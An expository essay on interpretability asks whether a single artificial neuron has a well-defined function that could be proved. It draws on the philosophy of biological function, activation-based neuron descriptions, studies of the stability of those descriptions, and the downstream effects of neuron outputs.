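# Whether a single artificial neuron has a well-defined function to prove

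## What a neuron computes and what a proof of its function would need

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another using many small units called neurons. A photograph or a passage of text goes in as numbers. The first neurons each combine some of these into a single new number, later neurons combine the results, and the network finally outputs a label or a guess at the next word. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights that determine how each neuron combines its inputs, adjusting them until the outputs are good enough.

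Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks by looking inside them, often describe a single neuron as having a job, such as detecting faces or suppressing repeated words. Their evidence is usually a set of examples. A proof would be stronger because it would rule out exceptions across a range of inputs, but it needs an exact statement to prove. It is far from obvious that "the function of this neuron" refers to anything exact.

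### The arithmetic

A plain neuron takes a list of numbers x (a vector), multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and puts the total through a fixed curve φ:

$$a = \varphi(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b)$$

The number a is the neuron's activation, and w_in holds its input weights. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron then contributes a·w_out to later layers, where w_out holds its output weights. The direction of w_out is the same for every input, and the activation sets how much of it the neuron adds. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write a layer's output as the sum of these contributions, one per neuron. They use "neuron" only for the direct output of a function like φ, which excludes the many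 other numbers inside a network.

In a transformer, the design behind current language models, x comes from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream as a running sum of the vector that the network first assigns to a token (a word or piece of a word) and everything that the layers so far have added. Layers read from the stream through their input weights and write to it by addition, and the stream does no processing of its own. A neuron's contribution therefore stays available to every later layer unless one of them adds something that cancels it. Modern transformers also rescale the stream to a standard size before each layer reads it, so x depends on the whole stream. If another component writes a very large vector, everything else in x shrinks.

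Many recent models use a gated neuron instead, which has two sets of input weights:

$$a = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The formula comes from Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that have adopted it. Swish is close to z when z is large, close to zero when z is very negative, and slightly below zero in between. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gated neuron can therefore activate strongly in either direction. This means there is no longer a simple answer to whether such a neuron is "on". Suppose w_in·x is −3. With a gate value of 2, Swish gives about 1.76 and the activation is about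 −5.3, so the neuron subtracts a large multiple of its output vector from the stream. With a gate value of −1, Swish gives about −0.27 and the activation is about +0.8, so the neuron adds a small multiple of the same vector.

Anyone who has the weights can compute the activation for any x and, apart from rounding, prove its value by writing out the sum. A claim about text is harder to prove than a claim about x, because computing x from a sentence involves all the earlier layers. But even a complete formula from sentence to activation would be more arithmetic of the same kind and would leave out the neuron's role.

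### Three senses of "function"

In mathematics, a function is a rule that assigns one output to each input. Every neuron has a function in this sense, and the equations above define it.

Philosophers of biology mean something else by the function of a heart, and they disagree about what. Robert Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, ties function to causal role. We explain a capacity of a system by breaking it down into simpler capacities of the system's parts, and a part's function, relative to that explanation, is whatever it contributes. The heart functions as a pump relative to an account of how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and wastes. For a neuron, the containing system is the network, and the capacity might be choosing the right verb form after a plural subject.

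The relativity matters because a heart's noise also contributes to something, the total sound of the circulatory system. Cummins admits that an account of bodily noise in these terms is presumably true throughout, but he sets it aside as uninteresting because it explains only that noisy parts make a noisy whole. On his view, talk of functions is justified to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, with the organisation of the parts accounting for the difference. He accepts that this is a matter of degree. That standard is reasonable for science but awkward for proof, which needs a definite answer about whether something is a function. His assembly line example raises a further difficulty. A worker on a line that makes several products may have a different function for each, and so may a neuron that contributes to several of a network's capacities.

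A rival tradition defines function by history. Larry Wright, whose view Cummins argues against, held that pumping is the heart's function because it explains why the heart is there. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, gives a more exact version, which she calls a proper function. Roughly, an item has a proper function if it descends by copying from earlier items, and if some effect of theirs helps explain why the line survived against actual competitors. An item can fail to perform its proper function, so a deaf ear still has hearing as its proper function. Cummins's account doesn't allow for such failure, because a part simply has the dispositions it has. Millikan regards both notions as useful and does not offer hers as the correct analysis of the word "function". She also denies that a biological device ever has just one proper function, since most have a series of them, each helping to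 bring about the next.

Selected purpose is attractive to anyone who wants to prove that a neuron does its job, because it allows for the possibility that the neuron fails. If we define the job by watching what the neuron does, the neuron cannot fail at it, and the proof is empty. In *Do retinal neurons also represent somatosensory inputs?*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein illustrate the problem with real neurons. Pressing on the eyeball makes people see light, so cells in the retina presumably respond to pressure as well as to light. The hypothesis that these cells represent both fits the recordings better than the hypothesis that they represent light alone, yet neuroscientists find it absurd, because eyes are for seeing. The same problem arises for a cell in the visual cortex that responds only to long, rope-like shapes. If its purpose is to help avoid danger, it represents snakes and responds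 to a garden hose by mistake, but if its purpose is to depict the scene, it represents long objects and the response is correct. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein conclude that no amount of neuronal data can settle such a dispute alone. They assume that what a neuron represents is independent of the scientist's interests, which a follower of Cummins need not accept. But the difficulty also applies to artificial networks, where even a complete list of a neuron's activations on every possible input would not settle whether it represents snakes or long objects.

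### What training can supply

An artificial neuron has a training history rather than an evolutionary one, and several philosophers have asked whether training can play the same role. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that the training of language models meets the selection condition that theories of this family impose. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also treats training as the process that determines which dispositions persist. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) is more cautious, holding that models clearly undergo something like learning but that it is less clear whether they undergo the relevant kind of selection.

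There is more to be said for training than the analogy with evolution suggests. Training works by gradient descent: it measures the network's error on some examples, the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. For a plain neuron and a single example, the change in the input weights is

$$\Delta w_{\text{in}} = -\eta\,(g \cdot w_{\text{out}})\,\varphi'(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b)\,x$$

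Here η is the step size, φ′ is the slope of the curve, and g measures how the loss would respond to a small change in the stream just after the neuron has written to it. The factor g·w_out is the change in the loss per unit of extra activation, so each step depends on how the neuron's activation was affecting the loss at the time. Evolution works less directly. Cummins objected to views like Wright's on the grounds that mutation alters a genetic plan regardless of what the resulting organ does, and that selection can only weed out bad plans afterwards. Millikan answers that an effect which helped ancestors to survive is still among the causes of the organ's presence today. Cummins's objection hardly applies to gradient descent, because the neuron's effect on the loss is used to calculate each weight change.

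Training does not meet the rest of Millikan's definition. Ordinary training revises one network in place, with no population of rival neurons competing to leave copies, so it is hard to say what a neuron was selected over. The unit of selection is also unclear. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) recalls the argument among biologists over whether selection acts on genes, organisms or groups, and one could ask the same about weights, neurons and whole networks. The loss measures only the network's final output, and the step above adjusts every neuron at once, computing each change as if the others stayed fixed. The formula also contains no description of the neuron's job. Added up over a training run, it gives a large sum of vectors, and whether that sum amounts to "for snakes" or "for long objects" is a matter of interpretation.

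Functions can also change. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* gives the example of a wallpaper cleaner that became a toy, and argues that a language model first trained to predict text could plausibly gain new functions when developers train it further to answer questions to people's satisfaction. A neuron may likewise take shape in one stage of training and persist because of the next.

In image networks, it seems that a neuron can be useful early in training and matter less later. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied ResNet-50, an image classifier, as it trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures. They scored each neuron (here a channel, one filter applied across the whole image) from 0 to 1 by how strongly it favoured a single class of picture. In the early and intermediate layers,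 these scores rose sharply during the first pass through the data and fell back within three to five more. Setting the most selective neurons to zero reduced accuracy more in the early passes than in later ones. Suppressing selectivity from the start left the finished network significantly worse, while suppressing it from the fifth pass onward made little difference. Ranadive and colleagues call the selective neurons that remain in the early and intermediate layers vestigial.

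The result has limits. Neurons were removed in growing groups, not one at a time, and in these layers removing random neurons did more damage than removing selective ones at every point in training. In the last group of layers, selective neurons stayed important throughout. Even so, the leftover neurons would have a function in getting training started if function is defined by history, but rather little function now if it is defined by causal role. Anyone trying to prove that such a neuron does its job would first have to choose between these definitions.

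### What "well-defined" demands

Mathematicians call a definition well-defined when it yields exactly one result and that result does not depend on how the input is written. "The numerator of a fraction" is not a well-defined function of numbers, because 1/2 and 2/4 are the same number but have different numerators. For a neuron's function to be well-defined, some description of the neuron's job must be true (existence), no competing description can fit equally well (uniqueness), and the description must still hold when the investigator changes arbitrary choices such as the test examples, the surrounding context or the coordinates (invariance).

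If any description counts, a function always exists, because the neuron's equation is itself a description. If function means causal role, uniqueness is in doubt, because a different choice of capacity can give a different function. Invariance can fail in ways that are easy to overlook. If we double a plain ReLU neuron's input weights and b and halve its output weights, every activation doubles but the network's output stays exactly the same. The claim "its activation exceeds 10 on questions" can therefore be true of one version and false of the other. Similarly, Gerstner and Schütze note that flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out in a gated neuron leaves its behaviour unchanged, yet a neuron that activated positively on questions now activates negatively on them. Neither change affects the product a·w_out.

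A claim that a proof can establish or refute, a specification, has to fix the inputs it covers, the property it asserts, and the quantifier, meaning whether the property holds for every one of those inputs, for at least one, or for some stated share of them. A typical specification reads

$$\text{for all } x \in X:\quad a(x) > 0 \iff P(x)$$

where X is the set of inputs and P is a condition that someone can check without consulting the neuron. "This neuron detects dogs" leaves all of it open. It does not settle which pictures count, how high an activation amounts to detection, or whether a single miss refutes the claim, and nobody has an exact formula for P when P is "contains a dog".

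The neuron alone does not determine how to fill these gaps. Millikan makes the same point about a washing machine. To analyse one in Cummins's way, somebody has to specify which capacity is of interest (cleaning clothes, or rattling the dishes in the cupboard), under what conditions the machine operates, and what may go into it. For a neuron, the operating conditions include the rest of the network, and somebody also has to decide whether a network with some other neuron switched off still counts as the same system.

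### A network small enough to check by hand

Two inputs and two neurons are enough to see these demands at work. Let x1 and x2 each be 0 or 1, and let

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

Both neurons have input weights of 1 and 1, and they differ only in the constant b. There are four possible inputs.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
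| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The table is a complete proof of the specification "for all four inputs, h1 is positive exactly when x1 and x2 are both 1." At least two specifications are true of h2. It is positive exactly when at least one input is 1, and it equals the number of inputs that are 1. The second implies the first, so they don't conflict, but the first describes h2 as an "or" detector and the second describes it as a counter, and both have proofs.

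The set of inputs matters as much as the property. If x1 and x2 can take any value between 0 and 1, the specification for h1 becomes false, because at x1 = x2 = 0.6 neither input is 1, yet h1 is 0.2. On the four original inputs, h1 equals both the product of x1 and x2 and the smaller of the two, so no proof about those inputs could favour one description over the other. At x1 = x2 = 0.6, the product is 0.36 and the smaller value is 0.6, so the two descriptions differ and neither fits h1. The formulas for h1 and h2 also do not include the output weights, and with different output weights the same two neurons can serve quite different outputs.

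## Describing a neuron by what activates it

The most common way to describe a neuron is by the inputs that activate it, as in "dog detector." These input-side descriptions look like good candidates for proof because an investigator can check separately whether an input contains a dog and whether the neuron activates on it.

### The standard procedure

Researchers usually produce such a description in four steps. They run a dataset through the network and record the neuron's activation on every item. They keep the ten or twenty items with the highest activations, called the top-activating examples. A person or another model then describes what these examples have in common. In careful work, someone also scores the description by how well it predicts the neuron's activations.

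Every neuron has ten examples that activate it most, even if it responds to nothing in particular, and people asked what ten examples have in common will often find something. A subtler problem appears in the two-input network from the previous section, where neuron h2 equals the number of inputs that are 1. Its top-activating input is therefore x1 = x2 = 1, and anyone who looked only at that input would conclude that h2 detects both inputs being 1. That description is correct for h1, but h2 also activates when just one input is 1.

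Instead of searching a dataset, one can start from some input and alter it repeatedly until the activation is as high as possible. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, note that this process is partly random, so two runs can produce different pictures for the same neuron. They consider datasets more useful for understanding a neuron, though the resulting descriptions depend on the dataset.

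### Labelled pictures and simulated activations

*Network Dissection* (2017) automated the naming step for image networks. Its picture collection, Broden, has labels at the level of pixels for colours, textures, objects, scenes and other concepts. A neuron here is again a channel, with an activation at each location in a picture. For each channel k, the method chooses a threshold that the activation exceeds at 0.5% of all locations in the dataset. It then compares the locations above the threshold, M_k, with the locations that carry the label for a concept c, L_c:

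$$\text{IoU}(k,c) = \frac{|M_k \cap L_c|}{|M_k \cup L_c|}$$

This ratio, intersection over union, is 1 when the two regions coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. The channel gets the label with the highest ratio. It counts as a detector if that ratio exceeds a cut-off, which *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) gives as 0.04.

That is a low bar, since two regions of equal size pass it if about 8% of each overlaps with the other. Low overlap is partly unavoidable because the channel is active at only 0.5% of locations. If a concept covers 5% of locations, the ratio cannot exceed 0.1 even when every active location lies inside the concept. But the labels can also fit loosely. When La Rosa and colleagues applied the method to the last layer of ResNet18, a small image classifier, on average only about 14% of a neuron's highest activations fell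 inside regions with the chosen label.

*Network Dissection* warns that its method gives a unit a low score if the unit matches a concept that people understand but the Broden dataset lacks. Conversely, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used free text instead of the fixed vocabulary to describe language model neurons. In its method, as outlined in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron of the older model GPT-2 was active and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on a passage, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.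 Other researchers have since used similar methods on the features of sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to represent activations using a few active features from a large learned set.

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports explanations for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority scored poorly, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, meaning that, according to GPT-4, they accounted for most of the neuron's behaviour at its top activations.

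### The description as a claim

A score of 0.8 is hard to interpret until we write down what the explanation asserts. The claim has the same form as the specification in the previous section, with a threshold θ in place of zero:

$$\text{for all } x \in D:\quad a(x) > \theta \iff C(x)$$

Here D is the set of inputs, and C(x) means that x has the concept. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) put explanations into this form, with θ = 0 and C(x) meaning that x is in the set of strings the explanation picks out. They then audited 300 of the GPT-4 explanations that had scored at least 0.8.

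An explanation can fail in two ways, and researchers tested for both. They had a language model write sentences containing words that fit the explanation, then checked whether the neuron activated on those words. They also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether those strings fit the explanation. On average, 64% of the fitting strings activated the neuron, and 50% of the activating strings fit the explanation. For example, GPT-4 had described one neuron as responding to four-digit years. The neuron activated on "1959" in a sentence about Cuba but not on "2003" in another sentence, and it also activated in a sentence about revamping a website. The explanations were much better than randomly assigned ones, which scored zero on a measure combining the two tests. All the explanations tested had high GPT-4 scores, but among them a higher score did not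 go with greater accuracy (the correlation was −0.1).

Huang and colleagues explain how a poor description can get a high score. The score used ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as activating on "2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages contains it. The description is wrong about half of what it names, but this error will almost never affect the score.

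As noted in the previous section, a phrase like "dog detector" doesn't specify D, θ or C. The dataset D is the easiest to overlook. If D is finite, we can prove the claim by running the network on every item, but people expect a "dog detector" to respond to dogs outside D too.

Changing the threshold can also change the description. In the two-input network, raising θ from 0 to 1 changes the description of h2 from an "or" detector to an "and" detector. Many methods instead count a top percentage of activations as high. If we double every activation by rescaling the weights, the threshold then doubles too, and the description stays the same. But θ now depends on the dataset D, so adding more dog pictures can raise the threshold of a neuron that responds to dogs. A top-percentage rule also counts some activations as high even when they barely differ from the rest.

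The concept C also has to be defined. Broden's labels cover only Broden's pictures. Huang and colleagues had to decide whether "between 2000 and 2003" in an explanation includes 2000 and 2003 (they assumed that it does), and they remark that such explanations often need further explanation. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) defines a concept as a function c(x) that gives the probability that the concept is present in a picture x. The values can come from human annotators or from a second trained model. A second model defines C exactly for every possible picture, so a proof can be attempted. However, the proof would show only that two networks agree, and any mistake the second one makes about dogs would become part of the definition of "dog".

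### Neuron 221 on three collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) published the best-known demonstration that D matters, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is an early language model that turns a sentence into lists of numbers. They took the final layer's list of 768 numbers for a special token that represents the whole sentence, and treated each position as a neuron.

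In the same model, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly followed a different pattern in each of three datasets. Among questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they were about events and began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. Among sentences from novels, they described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had looked only at the Quora questions could reasonably have called it a song-title neuron.

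To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from four collections, the fourth being a broader sample of Wikipedia. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and recorded any pattern they saw. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating examples or a random draw. The comparison also included random directions, which are random weighted combinations of the 768 numbers rather than a single number.

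| What the ten sentences were | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were mostly real, because random sets of sentences rarely showed one. But they were unstable, with each neuron showing an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Neurons also did no better than random directions, which bears on whether they are the right coordinates, a question for a later section. Even the patterns that annotators accepted covered only about seven of a neuron's ten top sentences on average, so a claim that a neuron activates exactly when its pattern is present would fail on some of the sentences that suggested it.

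Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, each collection occupies its own region of the space of BERT's lists, and a simple classifier can identify a sentence's collection from its list alone. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar lists, so the furthest points in almost any direction tend to be neighbours and therefore share a topic, whether or not the direction is related to that topic. Third, annotators differ in how readily they see patterns. One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

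Pooling the collections would often hide the problem. The ranges of a neuron's top ten values in two collections overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one collection outranked every top sentence from the other, so a pooled top ten would leave out the lower-ranked collection.

The study leaves open the possibility of stable descriptions. For 915 common tokens, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. Within a single collection, between 23% and 30% of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend, and 1.9% showed it in all four collections, far more than chance would produce. Some directions therefore track something across datasets, although the top ten sentences may be a poor way to identify it.

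The 768 neurons they studied are coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, the vector output by the last layer. These coordinates are not units that apply a nonlinear function to a weighted sum, and the result may not carry over to such units. They looked only informally at earlier layers (2 and 7), where they believe the same thing happens.

### Descriptions that change with the level of activation

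Top-activating examples show only what produces a neuron's highest activations. To study the rest of the range, La Rosa and colleagues sorted each neuron's nonzero activations into five groups, from lowest to highest. For each group, they searched for the best description using up to three concepts joined by "and", "or" and "and not".

In the lowest activation group, 93% of the 128 neurons inspected in ResNet18 received vague labels such as "black or blue or grey". Neurons in untrained networks received the same kind of label, so the search probably returns such labels when there is nothing to find. The share fell to 37% in the second group and was close to zero in the higher groups. Above the range where labels were vague, many neurons responded to more specific things as activation rose. For example, one responded to streets at several activation levels, in increasingly specific settings.

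Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they activate for several unrelated kinds of input. Neuron 368, for example, matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different parts of its activation range. Judging by eye, La Rosa and colleagues classed about 85% of neurons as polysemantic across the full range, though they caution that this judgement is subjective. Mu and Andreas had found 31% when looking only at the highest activations. A description based on the top 0.5% of activations can be accurate for those activations but misleading about the rest.

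One response is to give up on a single threshold and make a separate claim for each range:

$$\text{for all } x \in D:\quad \theta_1 \le a(x) \le \theta_2 \iff C(x)$$

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, do something like this for language models. Like Bolukbasi and colleagues, they use "neuron" for a coordinate of a hidden state. They took texts with known labels, such as news articles marked as world, sports, business or science and technology, and looked at each neuron's values for one label at a time. The values for each label formed roughly a bell curve, and for the neurons most strongly associated with a label, the curves for different labels had different centres and limited overlap. They therefore assign a concept the range

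$$[\mu - \tau\sigma,\ \mu + \tau\sigma]$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's values on texts with that concept, and τ is 2.5 in their main experiments. That range covers about 99% of a bell curve. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, neuron 1525 had its science-and-technology range centred on articles about microchips. Articles near the upper edge mixed technology with business, and those near the lower edge mixed it with sports or world news.

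I would not treat each range as standing for a single concept, though ranges describe a neuron more fully than one threshold does. Suppose two concepts have bell curves of equal width whose centres are two standard deviations apart. With τ = 2.5, about 69% of the first concept's values also fall within the second concept's range. Haider and colleagues report much more overlap in early layers and in neurons with weaker associations. Their curves also show only how activations are distributed for each concept. To infer a concept from an activation, we need to know how common each concept is, which again depends on the dataset, and texts on other subjects have no curve.

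### Filtering neurons and testing labels on new pictures

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, object to the assumption behind most of this work that every neuron has a well-defined function. Some neurons may be redundant, and a method that must label every neuron will label those too. Their method, SIEVE, first divides each neuron's 99th-percentile activation by its median activation and keeps the neuron only if the ratio is high enough. The threshold is ten in the main experiments. A neuron that responds about equally to everything has a low ratio and gets no description.

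For the remaining neurons, SIEVE takes the top 20 pictures, crops each to the part that activated the neuron most, and groups similar crops together. It then uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, to choose up to two concepts for each group. Finally, it tests each concept by using an image generator to draw new pictures of it. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron strongly enough to rank in the top 1% of its activations on the original dataset. For one neuron in ResNet-18, the top pictures suggested both small round beards and curly dense coats. The rates were 0.26 and 0.98, so SIEVE kept only the curly dense coats.

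Ji and colleagues report a mean activation rate of 86.29% for SIEVE on the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that also uses CLIP but has no verification step, reached 57.91%. Part of the gap arises because Ji and colleagues discard concepts that score below the initial average and then average the rest, which raises the figure. Without the verification step, SIEVE reaches 72.87%, which is still a clear improvement. The rate was lower, at 75.45%, on a network trained on satellite pictures, perhaps because the generated pictures looked little like real ones.

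New pictures are a better test than the ones that suggested the label, and allowing a neuron to have no description seems right to me. But the test checks only whether the concept activates the neuron, not whether other things do too. A neuron that activated strongly on every poodle and every sheep would get a perfect score for "poodle". A high ratio doesn't establish a function either. It shows that the neuron is selective, but the neuron could be selecting something nobody can name, or several unrelated things. A neuron that carries information in small, graded changes would fail the filter even if later layers used that information.

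### What a sample can guarantee

Yan and colleagues study the question of D mathematically. They observe that describing a neuron is like machine learning in reverse, because it involves finding a human concept that matches a neuron on some examples, whereas training involves finding a network that matches a human concept on some examples. In both cases the match can be better on the examples than in general, and learning theory has tools for bounding the difference.

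Suppose we measure similarity as accuracy, the share of inputs on which the neuron is active exactly when the concept is present. For a single concept fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far accuracy on n independent inputs is likely to stray from the true value. Searching through many concepts creates more chances for a lucky match. Yan and colleagues allow for this by dividing the permitted probability of failure, δ, by the number of candidate concepts, N. With probability at least 1 − δ, every concept in the list then satisfies

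$$|\text{measured accuracy} - \text{true accuracy}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.023. The concept that scores best on the sample is therefore at most about 0.046 worse than the best concept in the list, because the sample can overestimate the first concept's score and underestimate the second's by up to 0.023 each.

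The bound assumes a finite list of concepts and inputs drawn independently. The first condition is less restrictive than it sounds, because the bound depends on N only through its logarithm. Even if the list contained every 20-word string from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the bound would be about 0.10. But each string still needs a fixed function c, so the problem of defining C remains.

Independence is a more serious problem because the inputs must come from the distribution we want to make a claim about. Here, true accuracy means accuracy on other Quora questions, so a description of neuron 221 could satisfy the bound and still be useless for Wikipedia text.

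The choice of similarity measure can also make the guarantee uninformative. Yan and colleagues simulate a concept present in one input per thousand and a neuron that counts as active on 5% of inputs. The concept is present in only 1.8% of the inputs that activate the neuron, yet accuracy is 95%, because on most inputs the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent. Intersection over union is more informative (here it is about 0.02) but harder to estimate, since only inputs with an active neuron or the concept present count towards the sample. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 concepts, the error bound rises from 0.023 for accuracy to about 0.10 for intersection over union. If the measure is instead the share of concept inputs that activate the neuron, only about ten inputs count, and the bound of about 0.73 excludes almost no possible values.

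They also offer a way to report several candidate descriptions for a neuron instead of one. In their experiments, they resample the dataset with replacement 100 times, repeat the search each time, and collect the most frequently chosen concepts until these account for at least 95 of the runs. Their theorem gives a minimum probability that this set contains the right concept, provided that the right concept is in the original list and is more similar to the neuron than any other concept by a fixed margin. Those are the existence and uniqueness conditions from the previous section, so the theorem assumes much of what is in doubt about a neuron's function. Its formula also appears to treat the 100 runs as independent trials, although they all resample the same data and would share any bias in it.

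Testing a neuron on a sample of inputs cannot prove that a description of it holds for all inputs. If a description fixed in advance matched the neuron on 10,000 independent inputs without error, we could say with 95% confidence that exceptions make up less than about 0.03% of inputs. To rule out exceptions entirely, we would have to check every input or reason from the weights.

A proved description of what activates a neuron would still leave open what the activation is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The same inputs activate the neuron in both cases, and the only difference is how later layers use its output.

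## Describing a neuron by its effects downstream

OpenAI's full-stop neuron is hypothetical, but the same ambiguity appeared in a trained network long before language models. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a network to compute a surface's curvature from the shading in an image. Each unit's receptive field, the pattern of light and dark that activates it, closely resembled those of cells in the visual cortex that neuroscientists commonly take to be edge or bar detectors. Nobody had previously connected such cells with shading.

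The result shows only that the cortical cells' receptive fields are consistent with more than one function, not that the cells compute curvature. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that a neuron's function is hard to deduce from its receptive field alone, and that one should also examine its connections to later stages, which they call its projective field. An artificial neuron's projective field starts with its output weights.

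Turner, Salganicoff and colleagues (1989), in *Receptive Fields for the Determination of Textured Surface Inclination*, replied that someone who can see both fields still has to identify the computation. They trained a similar network to estimate the slant of a textured surface. Its 144 input units measured how strongly stripes of a given width and orientation appeared at six places in the picture, and its six output units stood for angles. The units in between had a band of positive weights with negative weights on either side, like an edge or bar detector, except that one axis was position and the other was the fineness of the stripes. Turner and colleagues could recognise this as a detector of slant because they had already derived from the geometry of perspective how stripes should narrow with distance.

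### The same neuron in three networks

The two-input network from the first section, with neurons h1 and h2, illustrates this without any training. The last three columns below show the network's output for three choices of output weights. XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h2 − 2·h1 (XOR) | h2 − h1 (OR) | h1 (AND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
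| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In all three networks, h1 has the same input weights and activates on the same single input. In the AND network, it provides the output. In the OR network, it reduces h2's count from 2 to 1, and in the XOR network, it reduces the count to 0. The table proves each description, but none follows from the formula for h1.

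The output weights don't determine a neuron's function either. Suppose a later component only checks whether the output of the OR network exceeds 0.5. Then h1 is unnecessary, because h2 alone passes the check on the same three inputs. Several components can also use the same neuron's output. *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input* (2016) makes this point about the brain, where one cell's output may have 10,000 branches that end among different groups of cells. In a transformer, every later layer can use a neuron's output.

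### Reading output weights as words

A language model ends by comparing the final state of the stream with one vector u_t for each token t in its vocabulary. The vectors together form the unembedding matrix. Each comparison gives a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, we can pick out the neuron's own share of a token's score. Leaving aside the rescaling of the stream, it is

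$$\text{direct effect on } t = a\,(w_{\text{out}} \cdot u_t)$$

Ferrando and colleagues call this direct logit attribution. Only differences between tokens' scores matter, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A neuron that adds 3 to the score for "France" does not make "France" more likely if it also adds 3 to every other token's score.

The practice of describing neurons by the words they promote owes much to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. A feed-forward layer is the part of a transformer that contains the neurons. Geva and colleagues observed that its formula is almost that of a key-value memory, a store in which each item has a key to match against a query and a value to return:

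$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The key k_i holds neuron i's input weights, the value v_i holds its output weights, and f is an activation function such as ReLU. Unlike a standard memory, a feed-forward layer doesn't force the matching coefficients to add up to 1. The formula only rearranges the layer's arithmetic, so it cannot show that the layer does anything resembling memory. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents retrieval as one interpretation of the layer.

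Geva and colleagues claimed that keys match recognisable patterns and values encode what comes next, and they tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For the keys, annotators read the 25 passages that most activated each of 160 neurons and found at least one pattern for every neuron. For the values, the researchers multiplied each v_i by the model's output embeddings to rank the vocabulary. Neuron 881 in layer 15 ranked "part" first, and "part" was the next word in 92% of its top 50 passages, as in "owing in large part". Neuron 3186 in layer 12 ranked "jail" first, but "jail" was the next word in only 4%. Few neurons had a match rate as high as neuron 881's, and in layers 1 to 10 the top-ranked word almost never matched the next word.

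The failure in lower layers may arise because ranking the vocabulary by v_i assumes that an early layer writes in the same coordinates that the final step reads. Geva and colleagues themselves call this assumption naive. If later layers first transform what the neuron wrote, those layers can use it even if the neuron's output weights look like noise when compared with the vocabulary.

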